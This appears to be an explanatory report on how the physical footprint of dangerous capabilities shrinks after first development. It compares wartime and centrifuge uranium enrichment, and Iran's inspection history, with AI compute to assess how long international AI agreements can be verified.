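# How the infrastructure needed for dangerous capabilities shrinks after first development, and what this means for verifying AI agreements

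## What a physical footprint is, and why verification depends on it

The *physical footprint* of a capability is the floor area, electricity, specialised equipment, staff and money needed to achieve it. Some dangerous capabilities had an enormous footprint at first and later lost most of it. The United States first enriched uranium on an industrial scale at a wartime plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which was obvious from the air. Other countries later did the same work in buildings that could pass for ordinary factories. Governments verify arms control agreements largely by observing buildings and tracking equipment, so a shrinking footprint makes an agreement harder to verify.

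Artificial intelligence (AI) may be going the same way. Researchers measure the computing power of AI chips in *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and satellite images can usually reveal a site of that size. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. If a capability that needs the large site today later needs only the container, inspectors who look for large sites will miss it. How long inspectors could verify an AI agreement therefore depends on how fast footprints shrink and how small a site they can still detect. For safety, this report leaves out design values, laboratory protocols, weapon-production timetables, ways to evade screening or inspection, and ways to remove a model's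 safeguards.

### The five measures of a footprint

Each of the five measures leaves a different kind of trace. Large buildings show up in aerial photographs, heavy electricity use in utility records, and equipment in manufacturers' order books. People who work at a site can talk about it, and banks record payments. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found methods aimed at all of these traces, including satellite surveillance, whistleblower protection and financial intelligence.

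The five measures do not necessarily shrink together. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, yet it draws about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. It is also expensive. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the typical capital cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. At that rate, which comes from much larger sites, 10 megawatts of server power would cost around $440 million. The owner also has to order hardware that very few companies can supply. An agreement can remain verifiable as long as at least one of the five measures stays large and somebody monitors it.

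### Being first, repeating, and staying at the frontier

Discussions of how hard a capability is to reach often conflate the resources needed to develop it first, to reproduce it later, and to stay at the frontier. The first developer has to do all the work, including trying approaches that fail. Anyone who repeats the result later knows that it is possible, often knows roughly which approach worked, and can buy better tools. Staying at the frontier means matching the leaders' current capabilities, which keep improving.

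The computing power needed to stay at the frontier of AI is rising steeply. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data centres of mid-2024 each had the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In late 2025 it forecast that the most powerful data centre of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, would have the equivalent of 1.4 million.

The cost of repeating a result, by contrast, falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives several examples. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic matched its performance for a tenth of the price. These figures compare single successful training runs and leave out the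 first developer's salaries and failed experiments, so the full gap between first development and repetition is probably wider.

Pilz and colleagues describe the fall with a small model. Let *i* be the money that a developer spends on computing. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the quality of the training methods determines what performance *p* those operations produce:

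*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, because chips do more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations. A given performance *p* therefore needs a smaller budget *i* each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys higher performance each year, which they call the performance effect. The leaders have the largest budgets and also gain from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

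The model is a simplification. Money for computing does not by itself supply good data or skilled engineers. Performance also sometimes has a ceiling, near which smaller developers catch up (programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s). But the distinction between the costs still holds, and it matters for agreements. How hard it is to enforce a ban on a fixed capability depends partly on the cost of repeating it, and the growing size of data centres is no evidence of that cost. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of the biggest spenders to help with the most severe risks "at least for a time", since dangerous capabilities should appear among those developers first and spread afterwards.

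### Four kinds of verification

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) counts both a parent checking that a child has brushed their teeth and a state checking on a nuclear-armed rival as verification. States use four kinds of verification: declarations, inspections of known sites, searches for undeclared sites, and tracking of supplies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses all four to check that states keep their nuclear programmes peaceful.

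A state first declares its nuclear material and activities. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, compare operating records with the state's reports, check the inventory, and install seals and cameras. Searching for undeclared sites requires wider powers, which states grant by accepting an Additional Protocol, a legal supplement to the basic agreement. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit more places, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, and can collect environmental samples outside declared locations. It also requires states to report on the manufacture and export of sensitive nuclear technology, so the agency can track supplies as well as sites.

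Searching for undeclared nuclear material is much harder than checking a declaration. In 2024, 137 states had both the basic safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 it could vouch only for the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any more. These unfinished evaluations show how long it takes to establish that something is absent, even for an experienced inspectorate with legal rights of access. They don't imply that the 61 states were hiding material.

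Researchers have applied much the same scheme to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of confirming that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules from that of confirming that there are no undeclared uses, at either known or hidden data centres. It considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes that authorities track chip supplies by obtaining the previous few years' sales records from manufacturers and distributors. The *Summary* (2026) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, adds that besides knowing where the chips are and how their owners use them, it helps to know what the resulting AI systems can do.

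All four kinds of verification need something physical. A declaration is useful if inspectors can count the declared items and compare the totals. An inspection needs a place to visit, and a search needs a signal that distinguishes the site from its neighbours, such as heat or a heavy power line. Tracking supplies works best with a product that few companies make and many buyers need. A new training method has none of these features, and neither does a file containing a finished AI model, because anyone with a copy can make another.

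Physical access also has limits. In a 1985 book on verification for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Allan Krass argued that arms controllers had vastly overrated on-site inspection, because no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. He thought inspectors were best used for routine monitoring of declared facilities, which leaves the search for hidden ones mostly to other methods.

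### Detection in time to respond

Finding a violation is of little use if the violator has already gained what it wanted. *FMCT Verification* (Ford, 2009), an essay on a proposed ban on making nuclear material for weapons, quotes the standard the American negotiator Paul Nitze applied in the 1980s. Verification is effective if one side can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later said it should also detect patterns of marginal violations, even those that pose no immediate risk. Krass preferred the narrower standard because he thought a system that treats every breach as equally important cannot survive the political quarrels it causes. The IAEA's basic agreement has a similar stated objective, "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material, according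 to *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept* (Larrimore, 2012).

What counts as a significant violation depends on the agreement. Ford observes that secret material for another 30 weapons would not overturn the strategic balance if a country already had 200 or 300, but a single weapon would matter at once in a world that had abolished them. If one violator is enough to do the harm, a ban on an AI capability is closer to the abolition case, and verifiers have very little room for error.

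The *verification window* is the period in which a violation still needs facilities or supplies large enough for others to detect in time to respond. Its length depends partly on the *detection floor*, the smallest facility that the other parties can expect to find with a given set of detection methods. The window closes once the footprint of repeating a forbidden capability drops below the floor and the violator's purchases of supplies don't reveal the violation. It can close sooner if the violator can finish before the other parties find the site, agree on what it is and act.

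Koopmanschap and Barten use a related idea, the "enforcement breaking point", for the threshold at which a policy stops working. They estimate that for finding data centres, this threshold is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide the site. The estimate comes from one analysis of public information. The real threshold could be lower, because intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, or higher, because a determined violator may be able to hide larger ones.

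Arms controllers faced the problem of shrinking targets long before AI. Krass warned that new weapons were becoming smaller, more mobile and harder to recognise, and that monitoring technology would fall behind. He thought the most effective remedy was often to ban testing during development. His example was the missile with several independently aimed warheads, which the superpowers developed in the 1960s. Other states could easily have verified a ban on testing it, but checking deployment afterwards was extremely difficult, if not impossible.

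### The case for verifying compute

Most proposals for checking AI agreements focus on *compute*, which means the computing work that goes into an AI model or the hardware that does the work. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total *FLOP*, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. H100-equivalents measure how much hardware is present, and therefore how fast the work can go. A small cluster that runs for a long time can perform as many operations as a large cluster that runs briefly, so a limit on total FLOP and a limit on cluster size do not restrict exactly the same activities.

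Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation for each answer, although a service with millions of users can keep many chips busy. The same chips can often do both, so the size of a data centre indicates how much computing its owner could do there, but not what kind. Inspectors would therefore want access even to known sites.

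The standard argument for basing verification on compute appears in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by independent scientists. According to the brief, current techniques for studying the inner workings of the most advanced models cannot prove anything reliable about those workings to another party. The brief gives five reasons why compute is easier to check. Developers of the most capable models need huge amounts of it, and those amounts have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are detectable. A supplier or government can withhold hardware, whereas data and algorithms are easily copied. Inspectors can measure compute. Supply is also concentrated, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

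Other sources support the points about detection and concentration. By July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. The Next Web (2026) reported a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States controls around three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15%, so an agreement between those two governments would cover about 90% of it.

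Verification is still difficult. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that developers can rent capacity in other jurisdictions, and that experts disagree sharply about building checks into chips. Some expect production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think states could verify compliance with rules at data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI on mobile devices, especially in weapons.

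Of the five reasons, the claim that compute is necessary looks the most likely to weaken over time. The Board supports it with the growth of the largest training runs, which shows how much compute a developer needs to stay at the frontier, but not how much a later developer needs to reach a capability that somebody else already has. If that second amount falls far enough, a violation will no longer require a large site, and the claim that compute is detectable will weaken too.

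## Uranium enrichment from Oak Ridge to the gas centrifuge

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and uranium bombs depend on, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to 3–5% for most power reactors and to 90% or more for weapons. This is difficult because the two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass and repeat the separation many times. Obtaining the nuclear material is the hardest step in building a bomb, and a state that does not make plutonium in a reactor has to enrich uranium. Enrichment is hard to inspect because it also has a legitimate use, and a plant big enough to fuel one commercial reactor has ample capacity for a weapons programme.

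### The wartime plant at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, made about 3,000 people in the Tennessee hills sell their land and built its enrichment works there. The largest plant, K-25, used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors pushed uranium in gas form against porous barriers that the lighter molecules passed through slightly more easily. Each barrier enriched the uranium very little, so the plant needed an enormous number of compressors and a cooling system to remove their heat.

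K-25 enclosed 44 acres under a single roof and employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, according to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. By 1945, he adds, it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, then a major industrial city. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *The War Effort in East Tennessee* gives a higher peak workforce of just over 25,000 in May 1945, which probably includes construction workers, while the Nuclear Museum puts the operating staff at 9,000 in three shifts. The site also had its own steam and nitrogen plants and one of the largest air-drying installations in the world.

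Much of the expense came from being first. Engineers began building K-25 before they had finished designing it, and they had only laboratory experiments to learn from, with no demonstration plant. The Manhattan Project also built two enrichment plants at Oak Ridge that used different methods. One of them, Y-12, employed 22,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Science at Oak Ridge*. K-25 turned out to produce more enriched uranium at lower cost, so many of Y-12's machines had shut down by the end of 1946, with the loss of over 20,000 jobs. The third plant, S-50, closed the same year. A country repeating the work in 1950 would have known to copy K-25 rather than the other two.

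### How the centrifuge disappeared and came back

The Manhattan Project also tried a fourth method, the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at very high speed so that the heavier molecules collect towards the wall and the lighter ones stay nearer the middle. Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first separated isotopes this way in 1934, using chlorine. The centrifuge was an early favourite for the bomb programme, and in 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), which draws on another of Kemp's papers. William J. Wilcox Jr., an Oak Ridge veteran, recalled in a 2006 interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project that Westinghouse built the machines and Standard Oil of New Jersey ran a pilot plant with them at one of its refineries. No other method had reached the pilot stage by then.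 But Beams could not make his centrifuges work well enough, and the project dropped them in 1944.

Kemp thinks the failure was avoidable. The engineering ideas that later fixed the centrifuge mostly dated from around 1900, so in his view wartime industry could have built a working machine. Wellerstein calls this a bold conclusion and points to the Manhattan Project's practice of trying many methods but usually giving each to a single laboratory, often under one eminent scientist. If Beams took a wrong turn, there was no second team to correct him. Kemp has the benefit of hindsight, but if he is right, the size of the Oak Ridge works partly reflected a missed opportunity and was a poor guide to how much plant the task needed.

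After the war, the United States had working diffusion plants and saw little reason to pursue other methods. Centrifuge research continued in Europe and the Soviet Union. In the early 1950s, a Soviet group that included Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist and prisoner of war, made the centrifuge reliable with a few modest engineering changes. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes how American spies later learned of this progress, which suggested that centrifuges might compete with diffusion after all.

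Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and toured Europe and the United States, hoping to commercialise the centrifuge. He spent part of 1958 and 1959 at Beams's university, teaching the Americans his methods, and his progress reports seem to have been unclassified. In 1960 the US government recognised the danger and tried to make the research secret again, but it was too late because foreigners working abroad had made the main advances. American scientists now needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges, while European scientists could continue more freely.

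West Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed a treaty in March 1970 to develop centrifuges jointly, and their companies founded Urenco the next year to sell enrichment. By 2004, according to NEI Magazine, Urenco's best machines did nearly a hundred times as much enrichment work as its early ones. Centrifuges now do all the world's commercial enrichment.

The technology also leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied its centrifuge blueprints in the 1970s and took them home. There he used his European contacts to build an enrichment plant for Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya, but Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting.

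Governments could hardly respond by banning centrifuges, because the machines are also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel. They also couldn't easily persuade other countries to buy fuel abroad. A national plant usually costs more than buying enrichment on the world market, but even triple the market rate would add less than 10% to the final cost of the electricity, because enrichment is a small part of the price of nuclear power. Many governments would pay that much extra for a secure supply.

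### Separating the method from the scale

Kemp contrasts K-25 with a small 1960s centrifuge plant just large enough for a minimal weapons programme. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the plant, which would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. He estimated that it might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. K-27, an eight-acre addition to K-25, cost about $59 million in 1945 dollars, or more than $700 million in 2014 dollars.

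The contrast is so large partly because the two plants do very different amounts of enrichment. K-25 and its later extensions produced most of the uranium-235 for the American Cold War arsenal, according to the Nuclear Museum, while Kemp's small plant would supply a few weapons. Comparing plants that do the same amount of enrichment is necessary to show what the change of method achieved.

The industry measures enrichment in separative work units, which count how much separation a plant has done, whatever method it uses. Commonly published figures are around 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit for gaseous diffusion and around 50 for modern centrifuges, a ratio of nearly fifty. If a diffusion plant could do the small plant's job, it would need about fifty diesel generators instead of one. That load would be conspicuous at one site, but it is far less than the electricity used by three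 Detroits, and the rest of the difference comes from scale. The ratio for Kemp's plant is probably lower than fifty, because the machines of the 1960s were less efficient than modern ones.

A diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor and a typical centrifuge plant about 160, a ratio of roughly sixty. The ratio for electricity per unit of work is similar, which implies that the two methods need about the same floor area for the same amount of enrichment. On these figures, the centrifuge saves power, but the fall from 44 acres to the size of a cafeteria comes almost entirely from doing less enrichment. These are round numbers for typical plants, so the estimate is good only to an order of magnitude.

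However, scale depends partly on method. Each barrier in a diffusion plant separates so little that even a plant with a tiny output needs a very long series of them, with compressors and cooling throughout. A centrifuge separates more at each step, so its owner can start small. This may be the centrifuge's most important effect on secrecy, because a government that wants only a few weapons can build a much smaller plant than diffusion would require.

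### Why heat and leaks stopped giving plants away

Heavy electricity use once helped intelligence agencies find enrichment plants. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein describes a Soviet magazine photograph of the inside of an electrical station near Sverdlovsk. Over several months, the CIA matched a switching board in the picture to the region's known plants and their power use. The analysts could not account for a large amount of the electricity, and by tracing it they found a gaseous-diffusion plant they had not known about.

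Centrifuge plants are usually hard to detect from a distance. A plant uses 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a building that prepares and serves food, so an infrared camera cannot distinguish it from its neighbours. It can also look like any other light industrial building. Very little uranium gas leaks out, because most of the pipework runs below atmospheric pressure and air tends to flow in through any hole. Instruments can still detect traces close to the plant, which helps inspectors check a suspected site but is little use for searching a whole country.

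Plutonium is easier to track than enriched uranium. Mike Lehman, in a reader comment on Wellerstein's article, points out that plutonium production releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that spreads through the atmosphere. American analysts measured the gas in the early 1950s and thought they could estimate Soviet plutonium output to within 5%. Uranium enrichment has no comparable marker. Lehman adds that analysts can look for large new buildings or unusual power supplies, but a building that holds centrifuges could just as easily hold looms.

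### Kemp's study of twenty countries

Governments that cannot count on finding an enrichment plant can still try to withhold its parts, and export controls on sensitive equipment became a central part of nonproliferation policy. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined whether these controls could still work by tracing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and studying what the machines require. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the research, he counts 21 programmes and says that he and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. He included countries that developed centrifuges for any purpose, such as Italy and Sweden, neither of which went on to build a weapon.

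Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of these 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. The two counts need not conflict, since a country with a small team may still have had some help.

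Kemp attributes this to countries becoming more capable while the technology stayed the same. A basic 1960s centrifuge is good enough to make weapons material. The tools and skills it needed were advanced at the time but later became ordinary, and he thinks the technical barrier had gone by the end of the 1980s. He thinks nearly all states could now build one without foreign help or any material that exporters can control, and says that once-secret American and British government studies support him. The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe in AI follows the same pattern.

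He concludes that governments should rely less on controlling technology and do more about the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as threats from their neighbours or a desire for status. Jenkins agrees, and sees the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 as evidence that political measures can work. Nearly every state has joined it, and only nine are known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work while members. Most of the countries Kemp studied also stopped short of building a weapon.

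Kemp would keep export controls. According to Jenkins, he accepts that they make a state develop its own machines and spend time solving problems that a supplier would otherwise have solved. They can also keep the best centrifuges out of reach, and Nextgov adds that he thinks they still hinder routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. Because better centrifuges do the same work in less space, controls that stop nobody from enriching uranium could still force a secret plant to be larger.

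### Why so many weapons projects failed

Recent attempts to build a bomb have gone badly, which is surprising if the technology is within reach of nearly every state. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 projects since the start of the nuclear age in which a country's leaders had clearly committed to building a weapon. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years. Six had failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

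Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it suitable for a bomb. Libya bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from Khan's network in 1997 and gave up its programme in 2003. Inspectors collecting the equipment found much of it still in the original packing crates. National poverty does not explain such failures, since the countries that failed had a higher average income per head than those that succeeded.

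Hymans blames management. In the first four nuclear states, including Stalin's Soviet Union, scientists and engineers largely controlled their own work. Leaders who rule through personal patronage can easily interfere in technical decisions, and they interfere more when they want the bomb more. They also tend to promote loyal people over competent ones. Hymans argues that China under Mao, an apparent exception, came close to failing. General Nie Rongzhen protected his experts from Mao's politics and finished three years early, in 1964. Hymans thinks the Cultural Revolution, which began two years later, would have wrecked an unfinished project.

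He argues that foreign help does not solve this problem. A well-run project can use it to move faster, but a badly run one may come to depend on unreliable suppliers, as Iraq's did. Training scientists abroad can also backfire. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists and engineers to Western laboratories from the 1950s, and several of the programme's leading figures stayed in the West.

Another possible obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Hymans cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argue that if the world lost interest in nuclear weapons, the communities of weapons researchers would shrink and their practical knowledge would gradually disappear, in effect uninventing the weapons. Their argument is about weapons research as a whole, but parts of the centrifuge's history fit it. Zippe had to go to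 Virginia in person to pass on what he knew. Iraq's centrifuge programme floundered until several German engineers joined it, and Libya had drawings and parts but could not turn them into a working plant. But 13 of Kemp's countries acquired the skill by themselves, so a competent team can evidently rebuild tacit knowledge, though it takes time and some failed attempts.

Kemp concedes much of this. He told MIT News that the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he thinks Libya's own institutions held it back and Iraq's may have done the same. But he expects such problems to matter in only a small subset of future cases, and Hymans disagrees.

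Kemp and Hymans disagree partly because their samples differ. Kemp's countries include prosperous industrial democracies with no particular need to hide, while Hymans looks only at governments that wanted a bomb, most of which since 1970 have been in the developing world. So Kemp's 13 out of 20 probably overstates an isolated dictatorship's chances of success, and Hymans's three out of ten probably understates what a well-run country could do if it decided to. Both samples are small, and outside events cut some projects short, although Hymans argues that Iraq's was already failing when the 1991 Gulf War ended it.

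The most worrying part of the Iraqi case for verification is that the IAEA and Western intelligence services did not know about Saddam Hussein's huge weapons project until they stumbled across it after the war. Bad management kept Iraq from getting a bomb, but it did not make the project any easier to find. Delay gives other governments more time to notice a violation, but they failed to notice Iraq's for most of a decade.

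### Laser enrichment

Many people in the field have long expected lasers to shrink enrichment plants again. A laser tuned to a precise wavelength adds energy only to atoms or molecules that contain one isotope, which changes their properties enough to separate them from the rest. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) repeats the usual claims that the process is much more efficient than existing methods and could have lower energy use and capital cost.

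No commercial laser enrichment plant exists yet. On 30 November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed Global Laser Enrichment to build and operate one at Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would recover usable uranium from the depleted uranium that the Department of Energy stores there. The project is large. The company bought 665 acres for it beside a former diffusion plant, according to World Nuclear News' *GLE submits full application for laser enrichment facility licence*. *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) puts the cost at $1.76 billion. The licensed capacity equals 47% of the enrichment that American reactor operators bought in 2025. The company hopes to start production in 2030 but has not yet made a final decision to invest.

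The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* records that the company received an earlier licence in 2012 for a laser enrichment plant at Wilmington, North Carolina, and ended it in January 2021 during a change of ownership. The company never built that plant, but it runs a test loop at Wilmington that has grown from laboratory equipment to an industrial-sized separator.

Critics worry more about imitators than about the Paducah plant, because other governments would learn from a commercial success that the method is worth pursuing. If lasers need less space and electricity than centrifuges for the same work, a secret laser plant would also be harder to find than a secret centrifuge plant. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to require companies applying for an enrichment licence to assess the proliferation risk. The NRC refused in 2013. Supporters of the technology reply that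 the process is secret and very hard to master, and that other countries have researched laser enrichment for decades anyway.

The centrifuge's history partly supports the critics, since American secrecy after 1960 did not stop it from spreading once other countries had working machines and an industry to build them. But laser enrichment looks more complicated than Zippe's changes to the centrifuge, which were simple. A company with experienced owners and government funding has still not built a plant fourteen years after its first licence. Laser enrichment is still in first development, and nobody has a commercial plant from which to estimate how much floor area or electricity a later, smaller one would need.

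## Inspecting small enrichment plants in Iran, 2002 to 2026

A centrifuge plant draws little power and can look like a workshop, so inspectors in Iran have had to rely on other clues. The exposure of the country's secret nuclear work in 2002 led to one of the most intensive inspection efforts in the IAEA's history, according to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012). When the agency's powers were broadest, they included continuous monitoring of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. By late 2026, its inspectors were visiting only one nuclear power station.

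### How outsiders found Natanz

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, said at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak, and that front companies were buying material and equipment for them.

American intelligence had probably found Natanz before the exiles who got the credit. Lewis (2007), a specialist in nuclear proliferation, cites reporting by the journalist Mark Hibbs that American analysts had suspected for about a year that Iran was building an enrichment plant there, based on imagery and data about Iran's purchases. In mid-2002 the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates. The exiles also wrongly described the plant as a fuel factory. Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, was the first to identify it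 publicly as a centrifuge plant, in December 2002. In an earlier Arms Control Wonk post, *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), Lewis wrote that he understood someone had leaked the American findings to the exiles.

He also says the analysts had been watching Iran dig two enormous holes in the ground. A government that was already looking could see the large-scale construction and the equipment purchases abroad, but the centrifuges themselves produced no signs it could detect.

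The IAEA's director general had planned to visit Iran in October 2002 but did not get there until February 2003 (IAEA 2003). Iran then told him about its enrichment programme, including a pilot plant at Natanz that was almost complete and a second, larger plant. Once inspectors had access, environmental samples from Natanz and another site, Kalaye, pointed to enrichment at both, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2003). Iran replied that some imported centrifuge parts had arrived contaminated, and that it did not know where they came from because it had bought them through third parties. That was at least conceivable, since Khan's network had sold parts to Iran.

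In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had admitted developing centrifuges for 18 years (PBS, 2003). The work had therefore begun in about 1985, 17 years before the press conference. Lewis believes the United States already knew that Iran had a secret centrifuge programme when the digging began. But knowing that a programme exists is much less useful to an inspector than knowing which building to visit, and the public record gives no address for the programme until Iran started building a large facility.

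### Fordow and the problem of late notice

Iran's next secret plant, Fordow, was smaller and better hidden. Iran built it beneath a mountain near Qom to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that this many machines need about 32,000 square feet (3,000 square metres), twice the ice surface of a professional hockey rink. The estimate is based on the spacing of centrifuges at Natanz, so it leaves out Fordow's tunnels and service rooms. The K-25 building at Oak Ridge covered about sixty times that area, although it also did far more enrichment.

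Construction of the Fordow plant began between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. The United States said the tunnels were on a base belonging to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear program* reports that Iran revealed the plant in September 2009, when Western countries were about to do so. Iran said it had built Fordow because of threats against Natanz. Inspectors first went inside that October and found construction well advanced but no centrifuges installed.

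As at Natanz, foreign intelligence services had found the plant at Fordow before inspectors saw it, but the visit provided evidence about its purpose that outside intelligence had not. In September the United States had said it did not know whether Iran meant to make weapon-grade uranium there. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, inspectors expected a plant devoted to low-enriched uranium for civil use but concluded otherwise after seeing its two halls. The Institute agrees with them but acknowledges that some evidence points the other way.

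Iran had also broken a rule about when a country must declare a new plant. The IAEA's original rule required design information no later than about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could spend years building in secret without breaking it. A stricter version, modified Code 3.1, which Iran accepted in 2003, requires notice as soon as the government decides to build. This matters most for small plants, which other countries may never notice from outside. A government can still build in secret, but under the stricter rule doing so is itself a violation, so nobody has to prove what the plant was for.

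Inspectors who know about one plant may still not know how many others exist. In November 2009 the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 countries that oversee the agency, called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any more nuclear facilities. A couple of days later Iran announced plans for ten more enrichment sites (Federation of American Scientists, *The Revelation of Fordow+10*).

### Watching the supplies as well as the plants

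Iran, six major powers and the European Union agreed on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or Iran nuclear deal, on 14 July 2015. Under the deal, inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants and also monitored what any other plant would need. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists the subjects the deal covered, including uranium ore concentrate, stocks of enriched uranium, centrifuge research, and the manufacture of complete centrifuges and their components.

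Inspectors monitored centrifuge components particularly closely. They continuously watched the places and equipment used to make rotor tubes and bellows, to confirm that Iran used the equipment only for purposes the deal allowed. Iran also agreed to apply modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights of access. Electronic monitors measured enrichment levels at declared plants between visits.

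A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges and uranium. If inspectors know how many centrifuges a country has made and where they are, its government cannot move some to a hidden hall without leaving a gap in the count. It would have to make the machines and obtain the uranium secretly too, and an informant or a foreign intelligence service could discover any of the extra sites. Iran Watch similarly says that having to build a secret chemical plant to prepare uranium for enrichment adds to the risk of detection. Proposals to track AI chips from the factory onwards rest on the same idea.

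Supply monitoring depends on an accurate starting count, so it cannot account for machines or uranium that a country hid before monitoring began. But it was inexpensive. The IAEA put the cost of checking Iran's commitments under the deal and the Additional Protocol at €10.4 million a year in 2025 prices.

### What Iran switched off

The agency began its checks under the deal on 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. On 23 February 2021 it stopped honouring them altogether, including the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and no longer allowed many of the agency's checks. In June 2022 it removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal.

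Iran did not cut everything at once, and the order matters. The agency's 2025 figures show when inspectors last checked each part of the system:

| What inspectors monitored | What it could reveal | Last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore concentrate | Uranium going to an undeclared plant | February 2021 |
| Manufacture of centrifuges and their parts | Machines going to an undeclared plant | February 2021 |
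| Additional Protocol and early notice of new plants | Sites that Iran had not declared | February 2021 |
| Electronic enrichment monitors | Changes at declared plants between visits | June 2022 |
| Stocks of enriched uranium | Material missing from declared sites | 17 May 2025 |
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | What Iran was doing in known plants | 27 May to 11 June 2025 |

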